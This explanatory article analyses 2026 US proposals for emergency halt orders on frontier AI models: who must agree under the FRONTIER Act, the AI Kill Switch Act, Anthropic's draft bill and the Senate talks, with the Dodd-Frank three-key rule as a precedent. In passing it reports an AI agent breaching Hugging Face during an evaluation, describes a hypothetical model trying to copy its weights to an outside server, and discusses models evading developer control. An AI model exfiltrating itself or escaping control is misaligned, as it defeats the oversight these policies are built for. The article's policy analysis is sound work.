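# Requiring several officials to agree before an emergency halt to AI

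## What does it mean to require several officials to agree before an AI halt?

A halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Members of the US Congress introduced bills in 2026 that would allow the government to issue such orders. A law of this kind can let one official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, decide alone, or it can give the order no legal effect until a second official or body agrees. That agreement is called a concurrence, and an official or body that must agree is called a required approver.

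The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Drafters usually identify them by the amount of computing used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, sets it at more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices.

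Governments ordinarily recall a product after it has gone on sale and hurt someone. With frontier models that may be too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). An order that only took products off the market would not have applied to that model. Release also makes a halt harder to carry out. A California government report recommends giving the state power to stop dangerous models, including their training, but acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا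 تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report. An official may therefore have to decide whether to order a halt based on a forecast of harm.

The US government has already forced two frontier models offline, under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export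 Controls Directive"* (2026) judged the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis for the order, since that act lets Commerce inform a company privately that it needs an export licence. The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone besides Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to it.

As of early December 2026, the US has no federal statute written for halting AI. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act.

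Until that changes, officials have to work with older laws. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the laws that might apply in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, two years before the Anthropic order. They counted export controls among the most promising and thought officials unlikely to use a 1934 communications statute that allows the shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency. They concluded that full oversight would need new legislation. An official who relies on an older law must also follow its rules on who has to agree, whether or not those rules suit AI.

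### Degrees of shared decision

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator contacts the Secretary of Commerce on a Friday evening about a company called Halden. Halden has not released its newest model, but several hundred employees use it to write code. The model appears from logs to have tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a server outside the company. Halden's engineers think the same logs show a harmless backup error. The Secretary drafts an order requiring Halden to halt training and internal use of the model for 30 days.

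If the law requires only notice, the Secretary signs the order, Halden stops that night, and the Secretary then informs someone else, typically Congress. Nobody who receives the notice can block the order. Members of Congress can call the Secretary to testify and can later narrow the power, so notice may still make an official more careful. Both House bills require that orders be reported to Congress.

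Consultation requires the decision-maker to ask for another official's view, but the decision-maker may reject it. The Secretary would have to call, say, the Director of National Intelligence before signing, but could still sign if the Director thought Halden's engineers were right. In energy law, the U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015) sets a limit of 90 days on certain emergency orders that may conflict with environmental rules. The commission that issues these orders must consult the federal agency with the relevant environmental expertise when it renews them. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require consultation, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide.

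A required recommendation is harder to classify because drafters can mean two things by it. A statute might require the Secretary to obtain a written recommendation from a technical board, but not to follow it. In the Halden case, the board would study the logs over the weekend and the Secretary could then overrule it, so this is a slower and better documented form of consultation. Or the statute might allow an order only if the board recommends one. The board then has a veto, even though only the Secretary's name is on the order. This differs from concurrence mostly in the roles, because the board advises on whether the danger is real and the Secretary still decides whether to act.

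Under a concurrence rule, the Secretary's signature has no legal effect, and Halden may go on training, until the Director of National Intelligence agrees. When the two officials agree, a reader of the record might not be able to tell whether the rule required concurrence or only consultation. The rules have different effects when the Director objects or does not answer. If the Director does not answer, a consultation rule lets the Secretary proceed after asking and waiting a reasonable time, while a concurrence rule blocks the order unless the statute provides otherwise.

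A court-order requirement takes the final decision away from the executive branch. The Secretary would apply to a federal judge, present the logs and argue that they meet the legal standard, and Halden would probably get to argue the opposite. In ordinary judicial review, the company sues after the order takes effect. Anthropic has circulated a private draft bill under which Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

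The strongest requirement is approval by the legislature. Halden would keep training until both houses of Congress had voted. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill needs 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. A measure approving a halt would also need 60 votes unless the statute had already set up a faster procedure.

This ranking measures how much power the second party has to block the order, not how quickly that party acts. A duty judge reachable by phone might rule on the Halden application by midnight, while a cabinet secretary on a long flight could delay a simple concurrence until morning. Statutes also combine these degrees, for instance by requiring one official's concurrence, consultation with two more and notice to Congress.

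### In parallel, in sequence or by vote

When the law names several required approvers, it matters whether they review a request at the same time or one after another. The approval delay is the time between a request for a halt order and the last approval it needs. Suppose three approvers would take 2, 5 and 12 hours to study the Halden file. If the Secretary sends it to all of them at once, the approvals run in parallel and the delay is 12 hours, the time the slowest approver takes. If each waits for the one before, the approvals run in sequence and the delay is 19 hours, the sum of the three times. Sequential approval has some advantages, since a refusal at the first step spares everyone else the work and later approvers can read the earlier ones' reasons. But later approvers may rely on those reasons instead of checking the evidence themselves, in which case the third approval adds less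 scrutiny than it seems to.

The law can require approval from only some of the officials. Under a k-of-n rule, a halt needs approval from any k of the n named approvers. A 3-of-3 rule therefore requires unanimity. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the Halden order would take effect after 5 hours if the two fastest approvers said yes, without waiting for the slowest.

Approval can also come from a vote inside one body. A five-member commission that decides by majority in effect applies a 3-of-5 rule to its members. A 3–2 vote issues the order despite two objections, whereas a rule that two cabinet secretaries must concur lets either one block it. However, commissioners usually share a chair, a staff and a briefing, so a mistake in the briefing is likely to reach all five, and their votes are a weaker check on the evidence than five independent judgments would be. Such a body can also be one of several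 required approvers. A well-known US example is the three-key determination, under which the Federal Reserve Board, the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Treasury Secretary must normally all agree before a failing financial firm goes into special receivership.

All of this assumes that approval comes before the order takes effect. The alternative is a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lapses after a fixed time unless officials take further steps. One such step could be later confirmation, meaning concurrence given after the order has taken effect. The Secretary could then stop Halden on Friday night and have, say, seven days to get the Director's agreement before the order lapses.

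If a halt requires later confirmation, it ends when officials fail to act, whereas during an appeal it continues. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a company could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

### Wrongful halts and missed halts

A government with this power can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful halt is a halt order that officials issue without sufficient grounds, by mistake or for an improper purpose. A missed halt is a warranted order that they issue too late or not at all. Stopping Halden would be a wrongful halt if its logs show a backup error, but letting the model run through the weekend would be a missed halt if it is copying itself out.

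Rules that reduce wrongful halts usually increase missed ones, and vice versa. Requiring a second official to approve the Secretary's halt orders can block some of those orders but cannot add new ones. The requirement can therefore prevent wrongful halts, but it can also prevent warranted ones. Delay adds only to missed halts, since approval for a warranted order may come too late even if nobody refuses. Letting any one of three officials act alone (a 1-of-3 rule) has the opposite effect, with fewer missed halts and more wrongful ones.

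The word "usually" allows for two exceptions. First, better evidence can reduce both errors at once, and an additional approver may have evidence that the first official lacks. Second, the logic assumes that the first official behaves the same way under either rule, which is doubtful. A Secretary who knows that someone else will check the file may examine it less closely, or may feel freer to ask for a halt because the blame will be shared.

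There is more evidence about the harm a wrongful halt could do than about the harm of a missed one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the June shutdown came with no warning or transition period and hurt the cyber defenders who had been using the models. Whether that halt was wrongful is still disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The harm from a missed halt can so far only be projected. The FRONTIER Act is concerned with incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that no incident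 the leading laboratories had recently disclosed came near that scale. This is only slightly reassuring, because the power to halt is meant to be used before the first such incident.

People who distrust a single decision-maker can point to the June order, in which one department took two leading products away from users worldwide in an evening, under a law that nobody had used that way before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. The circumstances added to the unease, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves an improper motive.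 But the power to shut down a company's main business is useful to anyone who wants to punish or favour that company, and if one official holds that power, they need to persuade only that official.

The opposite worry is that a halt requiring several approvals may come too late. Any one of the required officials can hold up the order by being asleep, travelling, unconvinced or afraid of the blame. Refusing is also easier than approving, because the disruption from a halt is visible the next day and the harm it prevents may never be. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" facing risks that would compound quickly. The public may share this worry. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites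 a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, although wanting a pause doesn't imply a view on who should order one.

Many people, including Amodei, have both worries. Rozenshtein notes that in the same month Amodei complained about slowness, he argued that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model and asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei's company received the Commerce letter days later.

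## Who would have to agree under the AI halt proposals of 2026?

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each let one cabinet secretary order a halt, after consulting other officials whom the secretary may overrule. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would require a federal judge's approval for a halt order. A group of senators was also discussing a role for the courts when its talks stalled in September.

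### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

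The Secretary must find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending one. The harm must exceed the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and must come from a single incident of a listed kind: the model gives someone non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. If Halden's model had copied its weights to an outside server, that would be evidence of evasion, but the Secretary would still have to connect the escape to harm above the threshold.

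The Secretary could order less than a full shutdown, such as forbidding Halden's employees to use the model while training continues, or permitting use only with specified safeguards. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that Halden trains in substantial part on its outputs. A developer that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

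The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new officer, before making the finding, before making the preliminary determination behind a provisional order, and before deciding whether to end an order. Subsection (b)(4) gives the Secretary final authority and rules out any reading that would make an order depend "on the concurrence of the Under Secretary". An objection from the Under Secretary therefore has no legal effect. Without the subsection, a developer who learned of an objection could argue in court that the order was void. A court might still set aside a final order if the Secretary had not consulted the Under Secretary at all.

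The Under Secretary would probably know more about the model than the Secretary, because the Under Secretary writes the rules for developers, receives their incident reports and licenses their outside evaluators. But the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who may hesitate to press an objection as a subordinate. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to record the advice or pass it on to Congress. Even if the Under Secretary thought Halden's engineers were right about the backup error, the Secretary could sign the order, and the committees that receive it might never learn of the disagreement.

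Outside evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, can prompt a halt but cannot order or block one. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire one. If an evaluator determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours of the determination. This limit does not include the time the evaluator takes to reach its determination. The Secretary may reject a referral or act without one. A frontier developer below the size thresholds can receive a halt order but need not have an evaluator, so the Secretary would have to learn of the danger some other way.

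#### The 45-day and 90-day orders

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

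Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Halden. Halden has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on day 10, the Secretary has until day 40 to hold the hearing and rule, and must issue a final order by day 45 to keep the halt going. If Halden asks on day 1, the ruling is due by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling, which is day 38 at the latest. A company that wants the provisional stage to end quickly therefore has a reason to apply early.

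A final order requires the full written finding, with the facts and reasons behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on current facts. A provisional order followed by one final order can stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

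At the hearing, the Secretary must show Halden the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, conducts the hearing. Halden can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Both procedures may correct an honest mistake about the logs, but they would be less useful to a company that believed the Secretary was acting in bad faith.

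#### When a court can step in

A company cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless it argues that the law is unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington can hear the case. The judge decides whether the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave rational reasons, so an order can stand even if the judge would have decided differently. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

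Under these provisions, the Secretary could keep a model offline for up to 45 days without having to defend the decision on its merits in court, by letting a provisional order lapse and never issuing a final one. Four congressional committees would receive the order within three days, but the public might not see the reasons, because only final orders and renewals must be published. Six weeks is a long time for customers to lose a leading product, and much longer than the interruption Anthropic's customers experienced in June.

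#### The bar on everyone else

Section 8 also bars every other department, agency, officer and employee of the United States, "including the President", from halting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can ignore an order that breaks this rule and can sue to block it. Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that House members of both parties had demanded in June to know why the administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could no longer use export controls for a halt based in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still restrict a model on other grounds, and a company might have to persuade a court that the stated ground was not the real one.

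The bar reduces the number of people who could order a wrongful halt, but it also raises the chance that a necessary halt never happens. A President who thought the Commerce Secretary was ignoring a danger would have to persuade or replace the Secretary, whereas without the bar the President might find another department with a usable law. A law that names one decision-maker and excludes everyone else gives one person the power to prevent a halt, a risk people usually associate with laws that require several approvers.

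### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

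Consultation would work differently here than under the FRONTIER Act because neither the Commerce Secretary nor the Director owes their job to the Secretary of Homeland Security, so they can object more freely than an Under Secretary can. They also have information that Homeland Security may lack. Commerce employs the government's AI safety researchers, who could study Halden's logs, and the Director oversees the intelligence agencies, which might know whether a foreign government controlled the outside server. But the Secretary of Homeland Security could still stop Halden even if both said the danger was unproven. Consulting them could slow the order, though less than requiring their concurrence would.

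If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a Homeland Security order to halt AI because of imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a halt on that ground unless it expressly refers to that section, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If its drafters added the reference, they would then have to decide whether either Secretary could act alone (a 1-of-2 rule) or whether one of them should have priority.

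### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, after the company had begun circulating it on Capitol Hill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft requires Commerce to go to a federal judge to suspend a model and bars every other agency and official from suspending one. A halt would therefore need both Commerce and the judge to agree.

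Anthropic's draft addresses harm of the same size as the FRONTIER Act does, but it lists fewer causes. Baker Botts describes three causes, which are a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also includes chemical and nuclear weapons. The draft as reported covers a model's release or use, while the FRONTIER Act expressly covers development too. The Commerce Secretary could therefore order some halts under the FRONTIER Act that would be unavailable under Anthropic's draft, even if a judge would have approved them.

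Under both texts, a dispute would probably end up before a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, Halden's model would be off while the lawyers argued, and the government would only have to show that the Secretary had decided lawfully. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running at least until the judge made a first ruling, and the government would have to persuade the judge that the danger was real.

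### The dispute over the draft

Safety advocates attacked the draft as soon as it leaked. Stanciuc reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it had made him "viscerally angry". Critics objected to the court step, the rules for evaluators, and the federal preemption (override) of state rules. Only the court step is about who must agree to a halt. Congress could adopt or reject each of the three parts separately.

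Shakeel Hashim, writing in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the draft would make a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Since the two texts share the same harm thresholds, the difference must come mostly from the court step and the shorter list of causes. The court step adds delay in every case, even when the judge agrees with Commerce. In the Halden case, government lawyers would have to write a petition from disputed logs over a weekend while the model kept running. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast the judge acts and how fast the danger grows. A Secretary with weak evidence might also decide not to file at all, and an attempt that never reached the court would leave no public record.

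Hashim's other main complaint was that evaluators could certify themselves, because the draft sets no standards for them and does not require a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete by offering developers the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft does require evaluators to register with Commerce and to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. It lets developers pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Developers also hire their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but the Under Secretary must license each evaluator and must revoke its licence if it departs from its approved plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.

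Lenient evaluators would do more damage if a court had to agree to a halt than if the Secretary could decide alone. A judge is unlikely to stop a company's main product on a Secretary's suspicion, and would want technical evidence. If Halden's evaluator had reported no serious problem, Halden's lawyers would show the judge that report. A Secretary deciding alone could give the same report less weight, although the order would later have to survive judicial review.

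The dispute over state law has little to do with halt orders. The draft would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state rules in the same areas, and Rep. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it was aimed at. Before the leak, Encode signed a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They did not take a position on which official should be able to halt a model.

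In response, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the draft. The company said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc. That concession addresses the complaint about state law but does not change the court step. In June the company had called for "surgical" preemption and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

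The same June framework called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments. Requiring a judge's approval before Commerce can use such a power is consistent with the framework, though it makes the power weaker than in either House bill. Anthropic had a strong reason to want this requirement, since Commerce had taken its two newest models offline that month without going to court. Critics can object to the requirement without thinking the June order was fair. LawAI took no side on whether the order was wise, but concluded from it that Congress urgently needed to create a federal framework.

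### The Senate talks

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks, spent September negotiating a bill of their own. They considered letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They were also debating how to involve federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

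Reuters added that companies would be able to challenge a decision to block a model in federal court, and that negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. This leaves open whether a court would have to approve a halt in advance or would only hear a company's challenge afterwards. Advance approval would make the Senate bill resemble Anthropic's draft, while a later challenge would make it closer to the FRONTIER Act, with one official deciding and the model offline while the case was heard.

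On September 10, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election.

The halt power may have been part of the reason. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* briefly summarizes a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, and that the company objected to giving Commerce "an ongoing injunction power". An injunction is a court order, so the phrase might mean a standing right for Commerce to ask a judge for one. Anthropic's own draft contains something similar, so it would be puzzling for the company to object to that.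 The phrase could also be a loose term for a power to issue orders without a judge, and an objection to that would be more consistent with the draft. The second-hand summary doesn't give enough detail to show which meaning was intended.

### Halts ordered by a state

All of these proposals concern federal officials. A state could in principle create its own halt power, as the California report of November recommends, and a state official could then stop a model without federal agreement. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act bars other decision-makers, but only among officers of the United States. The bill's separate preemption clause covers state rules on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would also block a state law requiring developers to get approval before training a model, but it does not mention orders to stop a dangerous one.

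A developer would surely argue that a state halt order conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. If the court did not, requiring several federal officials to agree would protect developers less than it seemed to, because a state could still order a halt under its own rules. A state halt power would also let a state protect the public if federal officials wrongly refused to act. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by saying in the bill whether states may order halts.

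### Where the proposals stood in December

By the end of November, Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan might advance the bill without him. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes concerns who may order a halt, but the first widens the gap on state law between her bill and Anthropic's draft.

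Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. The sponsors of both House bills would then have to reintroduce them, and could change the decision rules when they do. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

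President Trump may be a larger obstacle. He said in September that existing laws gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap in November that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Moran, a co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus would have no legal say over a halt order, but it could give members of Congress an independent view of the evidence when a Secretary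 notified them of the order.

The table compares the decision rules in the July versions of the two House bills, the leaked version of Anthropic's draft, and the Senate talks as of September.

| Proposal | Who starts a halt | Who must be consulted | Who else must agree | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, with or without an evaluator's referral | Under Secretary for AI Security | Nobody | Provisional order: up to 45 days. Final order: 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
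| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence | Nobody | Stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, by petition to a court | None reported | A federal judge in Washington | As the court orders |
| Senate talks | Under discussion | Under discussion | Possibly a federal court | Under discussion |

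## How does the three-key determination for failing financial firms work?

Neither House bill would let one federal agency block a halt that another wants. US financial law has contained such vetoes since 1991, and officials have worked with them under severe time pressure. The fullest version is the three-key determination, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for financial companies close to failing.

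After the determination, the FDIC, which normally insures bank deposits and deals with failed banks, takes control of the company and winds it up in a special receivership outside the ordinary bankruptcy process. Under the 2010 act, shareholders and creditors bear the losses, and the managers responsible for the company's condition must be removed. The government may therefore be taking a company from people who object, which makes the rule a plausible model for an AI halt.

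### The votes and the Secretary's decision

The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, section 5383 of title 12, sets out the steps. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC board first consider whether to recommend a receivership. They can do this on their own initiative, and must do it if the Treasury Secretary asks. A recommendation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the serving members of each board. The Secretary cannot make either board approve a recommendation, and the section sets no deadline for the votes.

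The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats and the FDIC board has five. With every seat filled, ten people must agree, including five governors, four FDIC directors and the Treasury Secretary. Three governors, two directors or the Secretary alone can block the determination. The boards' votes are formally only recommendations, but the Secretary cannot act without both.

The written recommendation must cover eight points. The boards must assess whether the company is in default or in danger of it, and how its default would affect financial stability and low-income, minority or underserved communities. They must evaluate the effects on creditors, shareholders and other market participants, assess how likely a private rescue is, and explain why ordinary bankruptcy would not be appropriate. They must also recommend what the government should do and check that the company meets the legal definition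 of a financial company.

The Secretary then has to make seven findings, several of which repeat the boards' questions, such as whether the company is in danger of default and whether a private rescue is available. This is slower than dividing the questions among the three bodies, but one body may notice another's mistake.

The Secretary must consult the President before deciding. The President has no legal veto but can dismiss the Secretary, so a Secretary is unlikely to go ahead over the President's objection. American Banker listed the president among those who had to approve when it described an older rule with the same wording. This misstates the law, though it is probably accurate in practice.

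If the company or its largest US subsidiary is a broker or dealer, two-thirds of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must agree in place of the FDIC. For an insurance company, the Director of the Federal Insurance Office takes the FDIC's place. The Director works inside the Treasury, so two of the three approvals come from one department. In both cases the FDIC need only be consulted, although it would still have to run the receivership.

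If the company does not consent, section 5382 also requires the Secretary to petition the federal district court in Washington, which has 24 hours to rule. If the court does not rule in time, the receivership goes ahead. Anthropic's draft bill would also have the government go to a judge in Washington, and a default of this kind would keep a slow ruling from preventing a halt.

Other checks come afterwards. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment, and the FDIC must report to Congress within 60 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the decision.

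### Why Congress divided the decision

Treasury proposed the power in 2009, after several nonbank companies failed or nearly failed. Its fact sheet, *Providing The Government With Tools To Effectively Manage Financial Crises*, already included the two-thirds votes, the consultation with the President and the SEC's role as a substitute. Treasury did not explain there why three bodies should have to agree, but it said the new power would follow the existing system for failed banks, which already required the same three approvals.

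Over the next year of revision, Congress left the number of required approvals unchanged but increased the findings the Secretary had to make from the three Treasury had proposed to seven. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* describes Treasury's plan as the template for the bills in both chambers, which Congress revised significantly before President Obama signed the act in July 2010.

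In the banking crisis of the 1980s, regulators often kept troubled banks open, and in many cases this made the losses larger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Congress responded in 1991 with the least-cost rule, which requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, so the FDIC usually cannot protect deposits above the insured limit, now $250,000. The systemic risk exception lets it do so if the FDIC board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury Secretary all agree. Congress probably required all three approvals to keep rescues rare, since it was trying to stop regulators from spending too freely.

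If so, the approvals were meant to keep officials from acting too readily, which is the same concern as a wrongful halt of AI. They were not designed to make officials act in time.

### A power without a track record

The government does not appear to have used the 2010 receivership power. Any use would be easy to notice because the FDIC and GAO would have to report on it. The House voted to repeal the whole scheme in June 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*, but the power remains in the U.S. Code.

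Officials have never used this power, so nobody knows how long the three approvals would take if a company's owners and lawyers were fighting them. The FDIC board might hesitate over a company it had never supervised, and the SEC has never had to vote in the FDIC's place. It is also unclear why the power has gone unused. Perhaps no company has needed this treatment since 2010, which would not be evidence against the rule. Or perhaps officials avoided the power because it looked slow and risky, which would mean the approvals had discouraged them from trying.

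### The older exception for banks

The systemic risk exception has been used. It requires the same approvers and two-thirds thresholds, and the Secretary must again consult the President. The Secretary must find that following the least-cost rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that departing from it would avoid or reduce the harm.

The Congressional Research Service counts six uses of the systemic risk exception, five in 2008 and 2009 and one in March 2023. There were fewer formal determinations, and GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) reviewed only three from the financial crisis. Regulators recommended the exception for Bank of America on January 15, 2009, and the government announced its assistance the next day. According to the FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis*, the formal determination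 never followed. Officials had announced the package without waiting for it, presumably because they regarded the Secretary's agreement as certain. The deal was never finalized, and the bank later paid a fee to cancel it.

### Wachovia, September 27–29, 2008

Wachovia was the fourth-largest US banking organization, with assets of $812 billion. Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual had collapsed earlier that month. The American Banker's *FCIC Challenges Official View of Wachovia's Downfall, Aftermath* covers a 2010 hearing at which the head of the official crisis inquiry asked whether regulators had considered the systemic risk before Saturday, September 27. Regulators conceded they had lacked data on how Wachovia's failure would affect the markets.

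Citigroup and Wells Fargo were both possible buyers for Wachovia. On Sunday evening Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, telephoned Wachovia's chief executive, Robert Steel. Steel (2010) testified that she told him neither bank could do a deal without government help and that the FDIC considered Wachovia a systemic risk. Later that evening Wells Fargo proposed that the FDIC share losses on assets the bank had not had time to examine in depth.

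The decision came early on Monday. By 8:17 a.m., Langton (2008) had reported in *Citigroup acquires Wachovia's banking operations* that Citigroup was the buyer and that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary supported the deal. The last stage, from Bair's call to the announcement, therefore took one night. According to the OCC (2008), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, Citigroup would bear the first $42 billion of losses on a pool of Wachovia's assets, and the FDIC would cover losses beyond that in exchange for $12 billion in preferred stock and warrants.

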